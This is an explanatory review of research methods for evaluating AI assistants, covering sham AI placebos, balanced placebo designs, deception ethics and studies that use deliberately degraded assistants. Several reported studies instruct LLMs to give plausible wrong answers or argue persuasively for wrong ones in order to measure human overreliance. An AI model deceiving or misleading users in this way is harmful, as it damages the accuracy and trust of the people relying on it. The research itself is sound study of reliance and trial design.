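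The first experiment recruited 369 people and excluded 114, mostly for misunderstanding the instructions. One group heard the webcam story. A second heard that the AI would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third heard that it had no AI. Only the second story significantly raised people's expectations of how well they would do, and the people who heard it also rated their own performance higher afterward. But they solved 71.1% of the puzzles, compared with 67.6% for the webcam group and 70.6% for the group without AI. Neither AI group's score differed significantly from that of the group without AI.

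In the second experiment, 75 people (of 100 recruited) each attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. This time the webcam story did raise expectations. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 both times, so their forecast was about right with the AI and too low without it. The story may have made them expect less of themselves without the AI, rather than more with it.

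The second experiment is weaker evidence against an effect on performance than it first appears. An approximate 95% interval for the sham's effect, calculated from the published test result, runs from 5 percentage points worse to 6 points better. Kosch and colleagues had planned to detect a difference of 2.8 points, but people's scores varied between the two rounds much more than they had assumed.

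People who expected a bigger advantage from the AI also tended to do better with it (r = 0.28), which the researchers took as partial evidence that belief affects performance. Practice could also explain this correlation. Half the participants used the sham AI in their second round, after attempting 40 puzzles, and that experience may have raised both their expectations and their performance.

Few people seem to have checked whether the AI was real. In the first experiment, participants who heard the story about mistakes could have checked whether errors led to easier puzzles, but they still rated the puzzles as better adapted than the group without AI did. Since difficulty varied at random, an easy puzzle would sometimes follow a mistake, and people may have remembered those occasions and overlooked the others.

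### When researchers describe the AI as harmful

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether a bad reputation would remove the effect or reverse it. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. They wore electrodes on their fingers, supposedly so that an AI could adjust the pace to their stress. Each person did 200 rounds with the AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive", but the pace varied at random in both.

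The researchers told 31 participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told another 33 that it had worsened performance, raised stress, and was unreliable and risky.

Both groups were optimistic about the AI. Averaged over estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at 142 of 200 rounds with the AI and 130 without it. Their actual performance was also slightly better with the AI "active". Among the 58 people with usable data, average response time was 604 milliseconds with it "active" and 611 with it "inactive", and accuracy was 90.1% compared with 89.4%. The description made no detectable difference to speed or accuracy, although a study with about 30 people per description could easily have missed a moderate effect.

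This gain in speed was only about 1%. Practice had a larger effect, making people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model of how people make quick decisions. The results suggested that participants took in information faster when they thought the AI was on, and waited for slightly more of it before answering. The researchers think greater confidence may explain this.

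Belief is not a fully convincing explanation of the effect, however. After learning that the AI was a sham, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in it. Another 27 said they had been suspicious, and 10 said they had not believed in it. The effect was much the same in all three groups. Some participants may have been embarrassed to admit they had been fooled, or the word "active" on the screen may have made everyone a little more alert.

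Participants might also have tried harder with the AI to please the researchers. Kloft and colleagues reject this explanation because people who heard that the AI was harmful should then have done worse with it. But participants may assume that researchers who have built an AI want it to work, even if they describe it as harmful.

In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description and predicted their performance without attempting the task. Those who didn't have to show that they understood the description expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI. Those who first had to answer questions about it correctly expected about 3 more, which is not distinguishable from zero. Part of the optimism therefore came from people who had not taken in the warning, but those who understood it still expected to be faster and to do somewhat better overall with the AI.

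### What people think and what they do

The mouse experiment by von Felten, Müller and Schöning, described at the start, is the newest of these studies and found no effect on performance. The table compares its results with the others.

| Experiment | Expectations | Ratings afterward | Real performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment (255 people) | Higher with one AI story, not significantly higher with the other | Same pattern | No significant difference |
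| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment (75 people) | 24.4 puzzles solved with AI, 21.1 without | Own performance still rated higher with AI | 61.2% of puzzles solved with AI, 60.8% without |
| Kloft and colleagues, laboratory experiment (64 people) | Higher with AI under both descriptions | Own performance still rated higher with AI | 7 milliseconds faster and 0.7 points more accurate with AI |
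| von Felten and colleagues (28 people) | About 5.6 out of 7 with AI, 3.6 without | No significant difference in workload or usability | No significant difference in speed or accuracy |

A sham changes what people expect much more reliably than what they do. Its effect on their opinions after use is less reliable than its effect on expectations but more reliable than its effect on behavior, and it depends on how researchers ask. The students whom von Felten and colleagues interviewed often described the supposed AI mouse as smoother or faster, although standard questionnaires showed no improvement. None of them suspected a trick, even when the interviewer asked about deception. A more elaborate story, with a fake sensor for the left hand, raised expectations no more than a story about software alone.

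A sham is therefore most useful in a trial that relies on participants' own judgments, such as how helpful the AI was or how much time it saved. If blinded graders score the work instead, these experiments give less reason to worry that belief alone explains a large gain.

They do not rule it out for chatbots, though, because someone writing a report can decide how long to spend and what to check. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Villa and colleagues in which people with high expectations of a sham AI took more risks. Belief could similarly change a writer's decisions without changing their writing ability.

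### A sham system for colonoscopy

*Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at a hospital in Sichuan, China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a colonoscopy with either software that flags possible polyps in the video or a sham system. The output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported the alerts. Neither the patient nor the doctor knew which system was in use.

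The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 165 of 484 patients with the real system (34%) and 132 of 478 with the sham (28%). The odds ratio was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). Doctors in both groups had an observer and did not know which system was running, so the difference probably came from the alerts rather than from doctors looking harder because they knew they had AI.

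Two trials without a sham found somewhat larger differences. An open trial in 2019 found adenomas in 29.1% of patients with AI and 20.3% without, according to the review *Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening*. *The single-monitor trial* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported 29.0% with AI and 20.9% with routine colonoscopy.

| Trial | Control group | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
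| Open trial, 2019 | No AI | 29.1% | 20.3% | 8.8 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Routine colonoscopy | 29.0% | 20.9% | 8.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Sham system | 34.1% | 27.6% | 6.5 points |

The extra 2 points or so in the open trials may not be due to doctors' expectations, because the difference in the sham trial has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Detection was also higher in both arms of the sham trial than in the other two trials, which suggests that the patients or doctors differed. The alerts differed too, because Liu and colleagues put them on the doctor's own screen and added a sound.

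Knowing that they have AI help also doesn't guarantee that doctors will perform better. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports an international trial with no sham, in which experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% with conventional colonoscopy. However, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* found that several systems improved detection across 48 trials. The three with the best evidence produced relative increases of 15% to 26%.

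### Why an alert is easier to fake than a conversation

An alert only marks a place on the screen or makes a sound, and the doctor can't query it. Doctors also know that detection software makes mistakes, so a false alarm doesn't show that the system is fake. Liu and colleagues counted 29 persistent false detections in 393 examinations with real software, mostly of folds in the lining of the colon.

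A sham alert system needs careful design. If it never raises an alert, doctors may eventually guess that it does nothing. If it raises alerts at random, doctors will look again at those places and might find something they had missed, which would mean the sham had helped them.

A chatbot has to respond to whatever people type. A participant can ask it something they already know, or ask it to rewrite a sentence, and will notice immediately if the reply has nothing to do with the request. If each question had a 10% chance of exposing a sham chatbot, about 12% of users (0.9^20) would still believe in it after 20 questions. With a sham detection system whose alerts each had a 1% chance of exposing it, about 82% of doctors would still believe in it after 20 alerts.

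Relevant replies could make the sham more convincing, but they may also make it useful. A chatbot that answers every request with "Who is your reader?" or "What is your main point?" contributes no facts, but its questions could still improve someone's report. The biased assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting trial may have helped people in a similar way.

### The balanced placebo design

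Comparing a sham AI with no AI measures the effect of believing you have help when you don't, but that belief may have a larger effect when the help is real. The balanced placebo design tests this by independently varying what people are told they get and what they actually get. Drug researchers have used it mainly with everyday substances such as caffeine, nicotine and alcohol, according to *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*.

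The table applies the design to the report-writing trial. Three of the scores come from the earlier example, and the 65 is a new invented score for people who get AI help without knowing it.

| | Told that AI is helping | Told that there is no AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets AI help** | 72 | 65 |
| **Gets no AI help** | 54 | 50 |

The four scores separate these effects:

- AI help without belief: 65 − 50 = 15
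- belief without AI help: 54 − 50 = 4
- both together: 72 − 50 = 22
- the interaction, or what is left over: 22 − 15 − 4 = 3.

The usual comparison between a working AI and a sham gives a difference of 72 − 54 = 18 points, which is the 15 points from AI help plus the 3-point interaction. The difference equals the effect of the help alone only if the interaction is zero.

*Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation* (Hammami, Hammami et al., 2016) found such an interaction with hydroxyzine, which causes drowsiness. The study randomly assigned 480 healthy volunteers to three groups. The first group took the drug twice, once told correctly what it was and once told it was a placebo. The second took a placebo twice, once told correctly what it was and once told it was the drug. The third took the drug once and the placebo once without knowing which was which, as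 in an ordinary blinded trial.

Volunteers rated their drowsiness over seven hours, and the researchers combined the ratings into a total. Taking the drug and knowing it raised this total by 139.7 units. The drug alone accounted for 58.3 units and belief alone for 40.8, leaving about 41 for the interaction. The ordinary blinded comparison put the drug's effect at 69.2 units, higher than the 58.3 for the drug alone, as expected with a positive interaction. But both estimates have wide intervals, so the size of this bias is uncertain.

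The sham-AI experiments by Kosch, Kloft, von Felten and their colleagues include only the bottom row of the table. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* calls this a "half" balanced placebo design, because everyone gets the placebo and only the description changes. This design therefore can't measure an interaction between the treatment and its description.

The hardest cell to create with a chatbot is the top right, where people get AI help but believe they have none. Software could secretly steady a cursor or choose easier puzzles, but people who read a paragraph of advice know they have received help. Researchers could attribute the advice to a person or a search engine, as Li and Aral did by labeling identical text differently. The comparison would then measure the effect of believing the help came from AI relative to believing it came from another source.

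### Whether an LLM can have a placebo

Zhang and colleagues say they did not blind participants in their biology study because "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". This is reasonable for their study, because participants would probably have spotted a sham AI during the first task if it gave irrelevant answers, and it might have helped them if it gave relevant ones.

That claim is too broad, because LLMs don't always work through open conversation. A sham could imitate the green, yellow and red flags that GPT-4o gave clinical officers in Kenya, though specific comments about a patient would be harder to imitate. Sham flags could also be dangerous, since a false green might reassure an officer who had missed something.

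Researchers can also study the effect of belief with a working chatbot, by giving everyone the same model but telling half that it is the latest version and half that it is an old one. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that a model's advertised performance affects how users perceive it and how satisfied they are. Long conversations would not expose the deception, because the replies are real. The design also shows how belief affects people's use of real help, which an inert sham would miss. But it compares belief in a good AI with belief in a poor one, and Kloft and colleagues' results suggest that people may remain optimistic about an AI that researchers describe as poor.

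A complete placebo for a chatbot would have to give people no help yet seem like a real chatbot for as long as they used it. These requirements conflict in open conversation, so a convincing placebo is much more plausible for a brief or limited interaction than for a trial lasting hours or weeks.

### Deception and debriefing

In an ordinary blinded drug trial, researchers don't reveal which treatment each person gets, but they say nothing false about it. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, contrast this with the balanced placebo design, in which researchers lie to people in two of the four groups. Researchers in a sham-AI experiment also lie if they tell someone that an AI is helping when it isn't. A sham-controlled trial of detection software can avoid this by telling doctors and patients that the system may be real or fake.

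Miller and colleagues object that lying prevents people from making an informed choice about whether to take part, and may persuade some to join who would have refused. It can also upset people when they find out. Patients have more reason to be upset than psychology students, who often know that experiments use deception. Patients may also trust their doctors less afterward.

The American Psychological Association's guidelines allow deception only if a study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method would work. Researchers must not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. Kosch and colleagues explained the deception at the end and offered participants the chance to withdraw their data. Kloft and colleagues asked for consent again after revealing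 the deception.

Miller and colleagues argue that such a debriefing may reduce the harm but can't give people back the choice they should have had at the start, just as compensation for an injury doesn't undo the negligence that caused it. Debriefing can also fail to reach everyone. Hammami and colleagues contacted only 266 of their 473 remaining volunteers afterward. All 266 gave full consent, but the other 207 may never have learned what the study was about.

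Miller and colleagues propose "authorized deception" as a solution. The consent form states that researchers have deliberately misdescribed some aspects of the study, that an independent ethics committee has approved this, and that participants will learn the truth at the end. This could make participants suspicious and change how they behave. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, students expected electric shocks that never came, and those warned that psychologists occasionally use deception were as anxious as those given no warning. But Miller and colleagues recommend a stronger warning, which says that the study definitely involves deception.

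Suspicion may be a bigger problem with sham AI than with placebo pills, because participants can test a chatbot more easily. People who take part in many online studies may also remember an earlier sham. Kosch and colleagues excluded participants in their first experiment from their second.

How serious the ethical problem is also depends on the task, since a fake puzzle assistant wastes 15 minutes of someone's time but a sham tutor could waste a student's semester. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises telling participants about AI involvement when seeking consent, which conflicts with the full balanced placebo design because that design requires secretly giving people AI help.

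Chassang and colleagues' two-stage design requires no lying, because researchers tell people their true chances of getting the real AI. It would suit detection software but not a chatbot, because it still needs a sham that people can't recognize.

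## Assistants that are made to give wrong answers

Participants can tell that a chatbot is a sham when it can't respond to what they type. A degraded assistant can respond because it is a working chatbot that researchers have altered to give some wrong answers. But those wrong answers can leave people worse off than if they had worked alone, which an inert sham is unlikely to do.

Researchers build assistants that give wrong answers mostly to study how people handle bad advice. They build them in three main ways, and each measures something different.

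| What researchers change | Example | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of answers | A chatbot is right on three questions out of six | Reliance: how often people accept an answer, right or wrong |
| A systematic bias | A diagnostic AI tends to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older | Detection: whether people notice what is wrong |
| A switch partway through | An assistant is accurate for two rounds and wrong in the next | Loss of trust: whether people stop relying on it |

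When an assistant's errors are random, people have to judge each answer separately because there is no pattern to learn. An attentive user could work out the rule behind a systematic bias. If the assistant starts with correct answers and later switches to wrong ones, people have time to start trusting it before the errors begin.

### A chatbot that is right half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The answers were right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search, or use any other source, while a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

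In the researchers' statistical model, seeing a right answer instead of a wrong one multiplied people's odds of answering correctly by about eight. Yet people were no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, and those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Some 82 people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did.

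Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy. People who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. This suggests that people who consult a second AI tend to do well anyway, rather than that the second AI helped.

The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot with a warm, enthusiastic style, which roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). They treat this as a particular danger of warmth. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more willing to accept any answer.

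Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the browser extension. Those who stayed knew the researchers were logging their visits, which may have encouraged some to check more than they normally would.

### An assistant that turns deceptive

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), Møller, Pierri and colleagues asked 917 people questions about news and history videos, in three rounds of three questions. One group had only the videos. A second also had an accurate assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. A third had the same assistant, but for the last round the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers, and over 90% of its answers in that round were wrong.

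The table shows accuracy for videos of one to five minutes, partly calculated from the published differences.

| Help available | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and accurate assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and deceptive assistant (third round) | 81% | 17% |

Watching the video protected people a good deal. But participants chose whether to watch, and having an assistant affected that choice, so comparing people within a column can mislead. In the deceptive round, people answered about 60% of the questions on these longer videos without watching the relevant part, so their overall accuracy was about 43%. The group with only videos watched the relevant part for about 75% of questions across all video lengths. If that share also held for the longer videos, the group's overall accuracy on them was about 77%. The overall loss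 would then be 34 points, more than the loss in either column, because the assistant both misled people and led them to skip the videos.

People's confidence in their answers averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, but some participants became suspicious. When videos were under a minute long, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 15.7% of answers with the deceptive assistant, compared with 7.9% with the accurate one.

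Møller and colleagues stress that their result combines the effect of bad advice with the trust people built up in the first two rounds. Separating the two would require another group whose assistant was deceptive from the start.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison. In one of its experiments, students discussed five reasoning questions with an LLM. The LLM argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. The fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence, and the LLM always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

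| Feedback on the first four questions | LLM had been right each time | LLM had been wrong each time |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

The LLM's record made a large difference when students saw the correct answers, but the difference was not statistically significant when they didn't. Møller and colleagues don't describe any feedback between rounds, so the two accurate rounds may have added less to people's trust than we would expect from the design. But their participants could check answers against the videos, unlike Jones and colleagues' students.

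### Doctors with faulty AI

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of systematically biased AI on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2022 and 2023. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three possible causes was. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate AI model, and three with a biased one. The models only gave predictions and could not hold a conversation.

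Participants' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. With heatmaps, the biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better than without them. Participants had little chance to work out how the model was biased from three cases, so they might have done better with more experience of the same model.

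*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of faulty LLM advice. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with conventional resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

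Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with errors in half the cases. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the loss on the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone, or whether good advice made them do better. A separate trial with 60 AI-trained doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, addresses the benefit of having an LLM at all.

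### Why a degraded assistant makes a poor control group

Let s be the share of questions people answer correctly alone, q the share of the assistant's advice that is right, and f the share of the time people follow it. If they follow right and wrong advice equally often, their expected score is:

f × q + (1 − f) × s

Suppose people score 60% alone and follow advice 70% of the time. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would score 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%. With one that is right 30% of the time, they would score 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39%. The gap between the two assistants is 42 points, but the good assistant improves on working alone by 21 points, so a trial that used the bad assistant as its control would double the apparent benefit.

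The size of this exaggeration depends on how bad the researchers make the control, not on how often people follow advice (f). The gap is f × (90 − 30) and the benefit is f × (90 − 60), so f cancels out when the gap is divided by the benefit. Researchers can enlarge the gap by adding errors to the control assistant without changing the good one.

Even a harmful assistant can look useful in this comparison. One that is right 50% of the time would lower people's score from 60% to 53%, but they would still score 14 points higher than people with the bad assistant.

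In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the standard model without heatmaps was 2.9 points better than no AI, and the biased models were 11.3 points worse. The standard model therefore beat the biased ones by 14.2 points, almost five times its benefit over no AI.

The formula is too simple in one respect, because people don't follow right and wrong advice equally often. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. To measure this well, researchers need to record people's own answers before showing them the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates how often people switch to the AI's answer, counting only cases where they disagreed with it at first.

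Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded 46 doctors' answers to dermatology questions before and after they saw the answers and sources of an LLM that made natural mistakes. The doctors answered 70.8% of the questions correctly alone and 82.6% after seeing the LLM's output. When they were wrong and the LLM was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the LLM was wrong, they gave up their answer 35.4% of the time.

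If people in the invented example behaved like these doctors, those using the good assistant would still score about 81%, but those using the bad one would score 53% instead of 39%. The gap between the two groups would be 28 points, while the good assistant's benefit would be 21. The bad assistant would be a less misleading control, but comparing against it would still exaggerate the benefit by a third.

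Bad advice doesn't always lower performance. The biased forecasting assistant described earlier gave poor forecasts, yet its users did better than the control group. A degraded assistant can therefore make the tested AI look better or worse than it is, and researchers can tell which only by including a group without AI.

### Testing several error rates

Degrading an assistant is more useful when a trial includes several levels of quality, because researchers can then see how people's performance depends on the quality of the advice. The table continues the example of people who score 60% alone. In the last column, they follow advice less often as its quality falls, from 70% of the time with the best assistant to 20% with the worst.

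| Share of advice that is right | Score if people always follow 70% of it | Score if people follow bad advice less |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 81% |
| 70% | 67% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 53% | 56% |
| 30% | 39% | 54% |

In both columns, the assistant neither helps nor harms when its advice is as accurate as the person working alone. Below that accuracy, the loss depends heavily on whether people learn to ignore the advice. A developer could use such a curve to decide how accurate an assistant needs to be before release, or how much an improvement in accuracy would be worth.

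Researchers still need a group without AI, even with the curve. If they tested only the best and worst assistants and assumed a constant follow rate, they could estimate the unaided score from the two results. They would correctly get 60% from the middle column, but about 74% from the last column.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback determines which column is more realistic. The researchers gave students an LLM that had been right on all, half or none of four earlier questions, then had it argue against the student's answer to a question the student felt unsure about. When students had received feedback on the earlier questions, the LLM persuaded 95% of them if it had been right on all four, 80% if it had been right on half and 61% if it had been right on none. In a separate experiment without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

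Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured demand for an AI tool at different error rates. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use it and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

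Someone who expected the same success rates and cared only about average winnings would have valued the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents across the three groups instead of 20, so people seem to have reacted weakly to the errors. But they had to write their own prompts, and may have doubted they could succeed even with a reliable tool.

Researchers can vary other aspects of quality too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) randomly assigned people to one of five assistants. Four were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence matched their correctness. The fifth was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence was an almost perfect guide to whether it was right. This design tests whether a less accurate assistant can be more useful if people can tell when to ignore it.

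### Making the errors realistic

Natural errors can be too rare to study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI help for pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). At that rate, the 22 doctors in Pakistan who received faulty advice would have seen about three wrong recommendations between them, instead of the 66 that were planted.

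Planting errors makes reliance easier to measure, but it exaggerates the average harm. If each error lowers a score by 28 points, as estimated above, an assistant with errors in half its answers lowers the average score by 14 points, and one with a 2.3% error rate lowers it by about 0.6. Each error could do more harm in ordinary use, however, because people may stop checking an assistant that is almost always right.

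How an error is presented also matters. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the LLM's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors' judgments of the sources were not randomized, but the difference suggests that changing the citations attached to the same mistake could produce very different estimates of reliance.

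Researchers can get realistic errors by collecting them from real models, as in the product-search experiment, which used a question that GPT-3.5 often got wrong. Yazan and colleagues repeatedly sampled their chatbot until it produced both a right and a wrong answer to each question, then edited the two to have a similar structure. Jones and colleagues instead told GPT-4.5 to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. Their results may therefore apply more to deliberate deception than to ordinary mistakes, which don't usually come with a determined effort to persuade.

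Realistic errors can be debatable, though. Yazan and colleagues asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. They counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as the chatbot's error, but acknowledged that the answer depends on what counts as recognition, so a participant who agreed with the chatbot may have had good reasons. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that people may behave differently in studies with unrealistic AI systems than they do with real ones.

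### What participants notice

Asking people how often an assistant was wrong gives different results from measuring how often they follow it. In Jones and colleagues' study, students rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the correct answers gave average ratings of 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6 to assistants that had been right on all, half or none of the first four questions. Without feedback, the ratings were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. The students without feedback had noticed some difference, but it didn't affect how often the assistant persuaded them on the last question.

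Even students who knew that the assistant was often wrong thought accidental mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told the assistant to argue for wrong answers. A trial can therefore show that people lose trust in an assistant without showing that they have recognized it as malicious.

Detection scores should also be compared with scores on error-free work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked people to judge AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. They were generally less accurate on those with errors. Someone who accepted everything would show the same pattern, scoring perfectly on the error-free work and zero on the rest, so a good average score does not prove that people can spot errors.

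If participants notice that something is wrong, they may suspect the researchers as well as the assistant. They might then check its answers more than they would at home, or stop using it. Researchers can ask participants about suspicion at the end of the trial, but asking earlier could make them suspicious.

### Correcting false information afterward

People who believe a false answer may remember it after the study, so researchers need to correct it as well as admit the deception. Møller and colleagues told participants at the end that a deceptive assistant may have given them incorrect information. The study's questions were about real events, such as the 2025 Louvre robbery, and a general warning doesn't tell people which of their answers were wrong.

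Jones and colleagues went further. Their consent form said that the study involved some deception, an approach similar to the "authorized deception" described earlier. At the end, they explained that the advisor was an LLM instructed to argue for certain answers, and gave each student the questions with the correct answers.

Correcting wrong answers can conflict with a study's design, because telling people the right answer after each question changes how much they trust the assistant. A study of reliance without feedback has to leave errors uncorrected until the end, and people who drop out early may never see the corrections. This matters little for a probability puzzle but more for medical advice, where researchers could send the corrections separately to everyone who took part and explain why each wrong answer was wrong, so that people don't just remember having seen it.

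## Whether a comparison tool equalizes expectation, novelty and effort

People given different tools can expect different results, even when the control group's tool, such as a search engine or a flawed assistant, is meant to keep both groups equally hopeful, interested and busy. Psychologists had this problem in studies of video games before ChatGPT existed.

### The video-game argument

In several studies, people who trained on action games improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who spent the same time on slower games. The slower games were an active control, so researchers credited the difference to the action games. Walter Boot, Daniel Simons and two colleagues objected in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that players know which game they are playing and may expect more from one than from another.

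The University of Illinois News Bureau describes two surveys of 200 people each. Each person watched a short video of an action game (*Unreal Tournament*) or a typical control game (*Tetris* or *The Sims*). They then read about the tests used in the game-training studies and said whether playing the game they saw would improve their performance. People who saw the action game expected more improvement than those who saw a control game on exactly the tests where action-game players had improved more.

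Boot and colleagues concluded that an active control rules out expectation as an explanation only if both groups expect the same improvement. Researchers therefore need to measure expectations for each outcome rather than assume they match. Office workers, for example, might expect a chatbot to make them faster than a search engine would, but no more accurate. Expectation could then explain a difference in speed but not a difference in accuracy.

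The surveys are compatible with the games having an effect of their own. People may expect more from the action game because it trains attention better, and their predictions would then match the results without causing them. This seems even more likely with chatbots, since many participants have already used one and know roughly how much it helps. A difference in expectations therefore shows only that belief could explain a result. The sham-AI experiments described earlier suggest that belief alone often has little effect on performance.

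An active control can also raise expectations as high as the treatment does. Stothart, Simons and colleagues (2014) ran a similar survey about exercise programs in *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* Trials had found that regular walking improved thinking more than stretching and toning did. Survey respondents who read about walking did not expect significantly more improvement than those who read about stretching, and on some measures they expected slightly less. If people expect more from the control activity, expectation can't easily explain why the other group improves more.

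This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Stothart and colleagues kept only 171 of the 657 people they recruited. Some of those they excluded had heard that exercise helps thinking, and people like them might join a real trial expecting a lot from walking. The remaining sample was also too small to rule out a moderate difference in expectations.

Surveys of expectations can help researchers choose a comparator before a trial begins. *Perceptions of Brain Training*, a survey of how much people expect to benefit from popular activities, suggests using its ratings to find a control activity that people expect to help about as much as the treatment. AI researchers could do the same by showing a search engine to one sample and a chatbot to another, then asking each how much they expect the tool to help with the task.

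### How well each comparator matches the chatbot

The table shows how well each comparator is likely to match a new chatbot.

| Comparator | Expected gain | Novelty | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Usually lower | Lower, since nearly everyone has used one | More reading and selecting |
| Older model | Similar at first, if people don't know which model they have | Similar | Similar, unless poor answers lead people to give up |
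| Sham AI | Similar until someone asks it a real question | Similar at first | Likely to fall once people see that it is useless |
| Degraded assistant | Similar until people notice errors | Similar | May rise if people start checking its answers |

Of these comparators, a search engine matches an AI assistant least well on expectation and novelty, though the novelty gap is smaller among people who use chatbots every day. But familiarity may not remove the difference in expectations, because in an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, an AI label raised expectations even for an ordinary computer mouse.

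People may lose faith in an older model as they use it, even if its label and appearance match the new one's. If they lose faith because it gives bad answers, their disappointment is an effect of the model, and a trial comparing the two models should include it. The comparison is less fair if people recognize the older model's style and remember reading that it is out of date, because they are then reacting to its reputation.

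### Measuring expected gain

The best time to ask people about their expectations is after they have tried the tool and seen what the task involves, but before they start the task. Kloft and colleagues gave participants 50 practice rounds, then asked how many of the next 200 they would get right with the AI on and how many with it off. The difference between the two estimates is the expected gain, in the same units as the actual result.

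A report-writing trial could similarly ask people what score they expect with their assigned tool and without it. Suppose the chatbot group expects to gain 15 points and the search group expects to gain 5. Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting the 10-point difference from the result, because higher expectations may not have raised the chatbot group's scores by that much, or at all.

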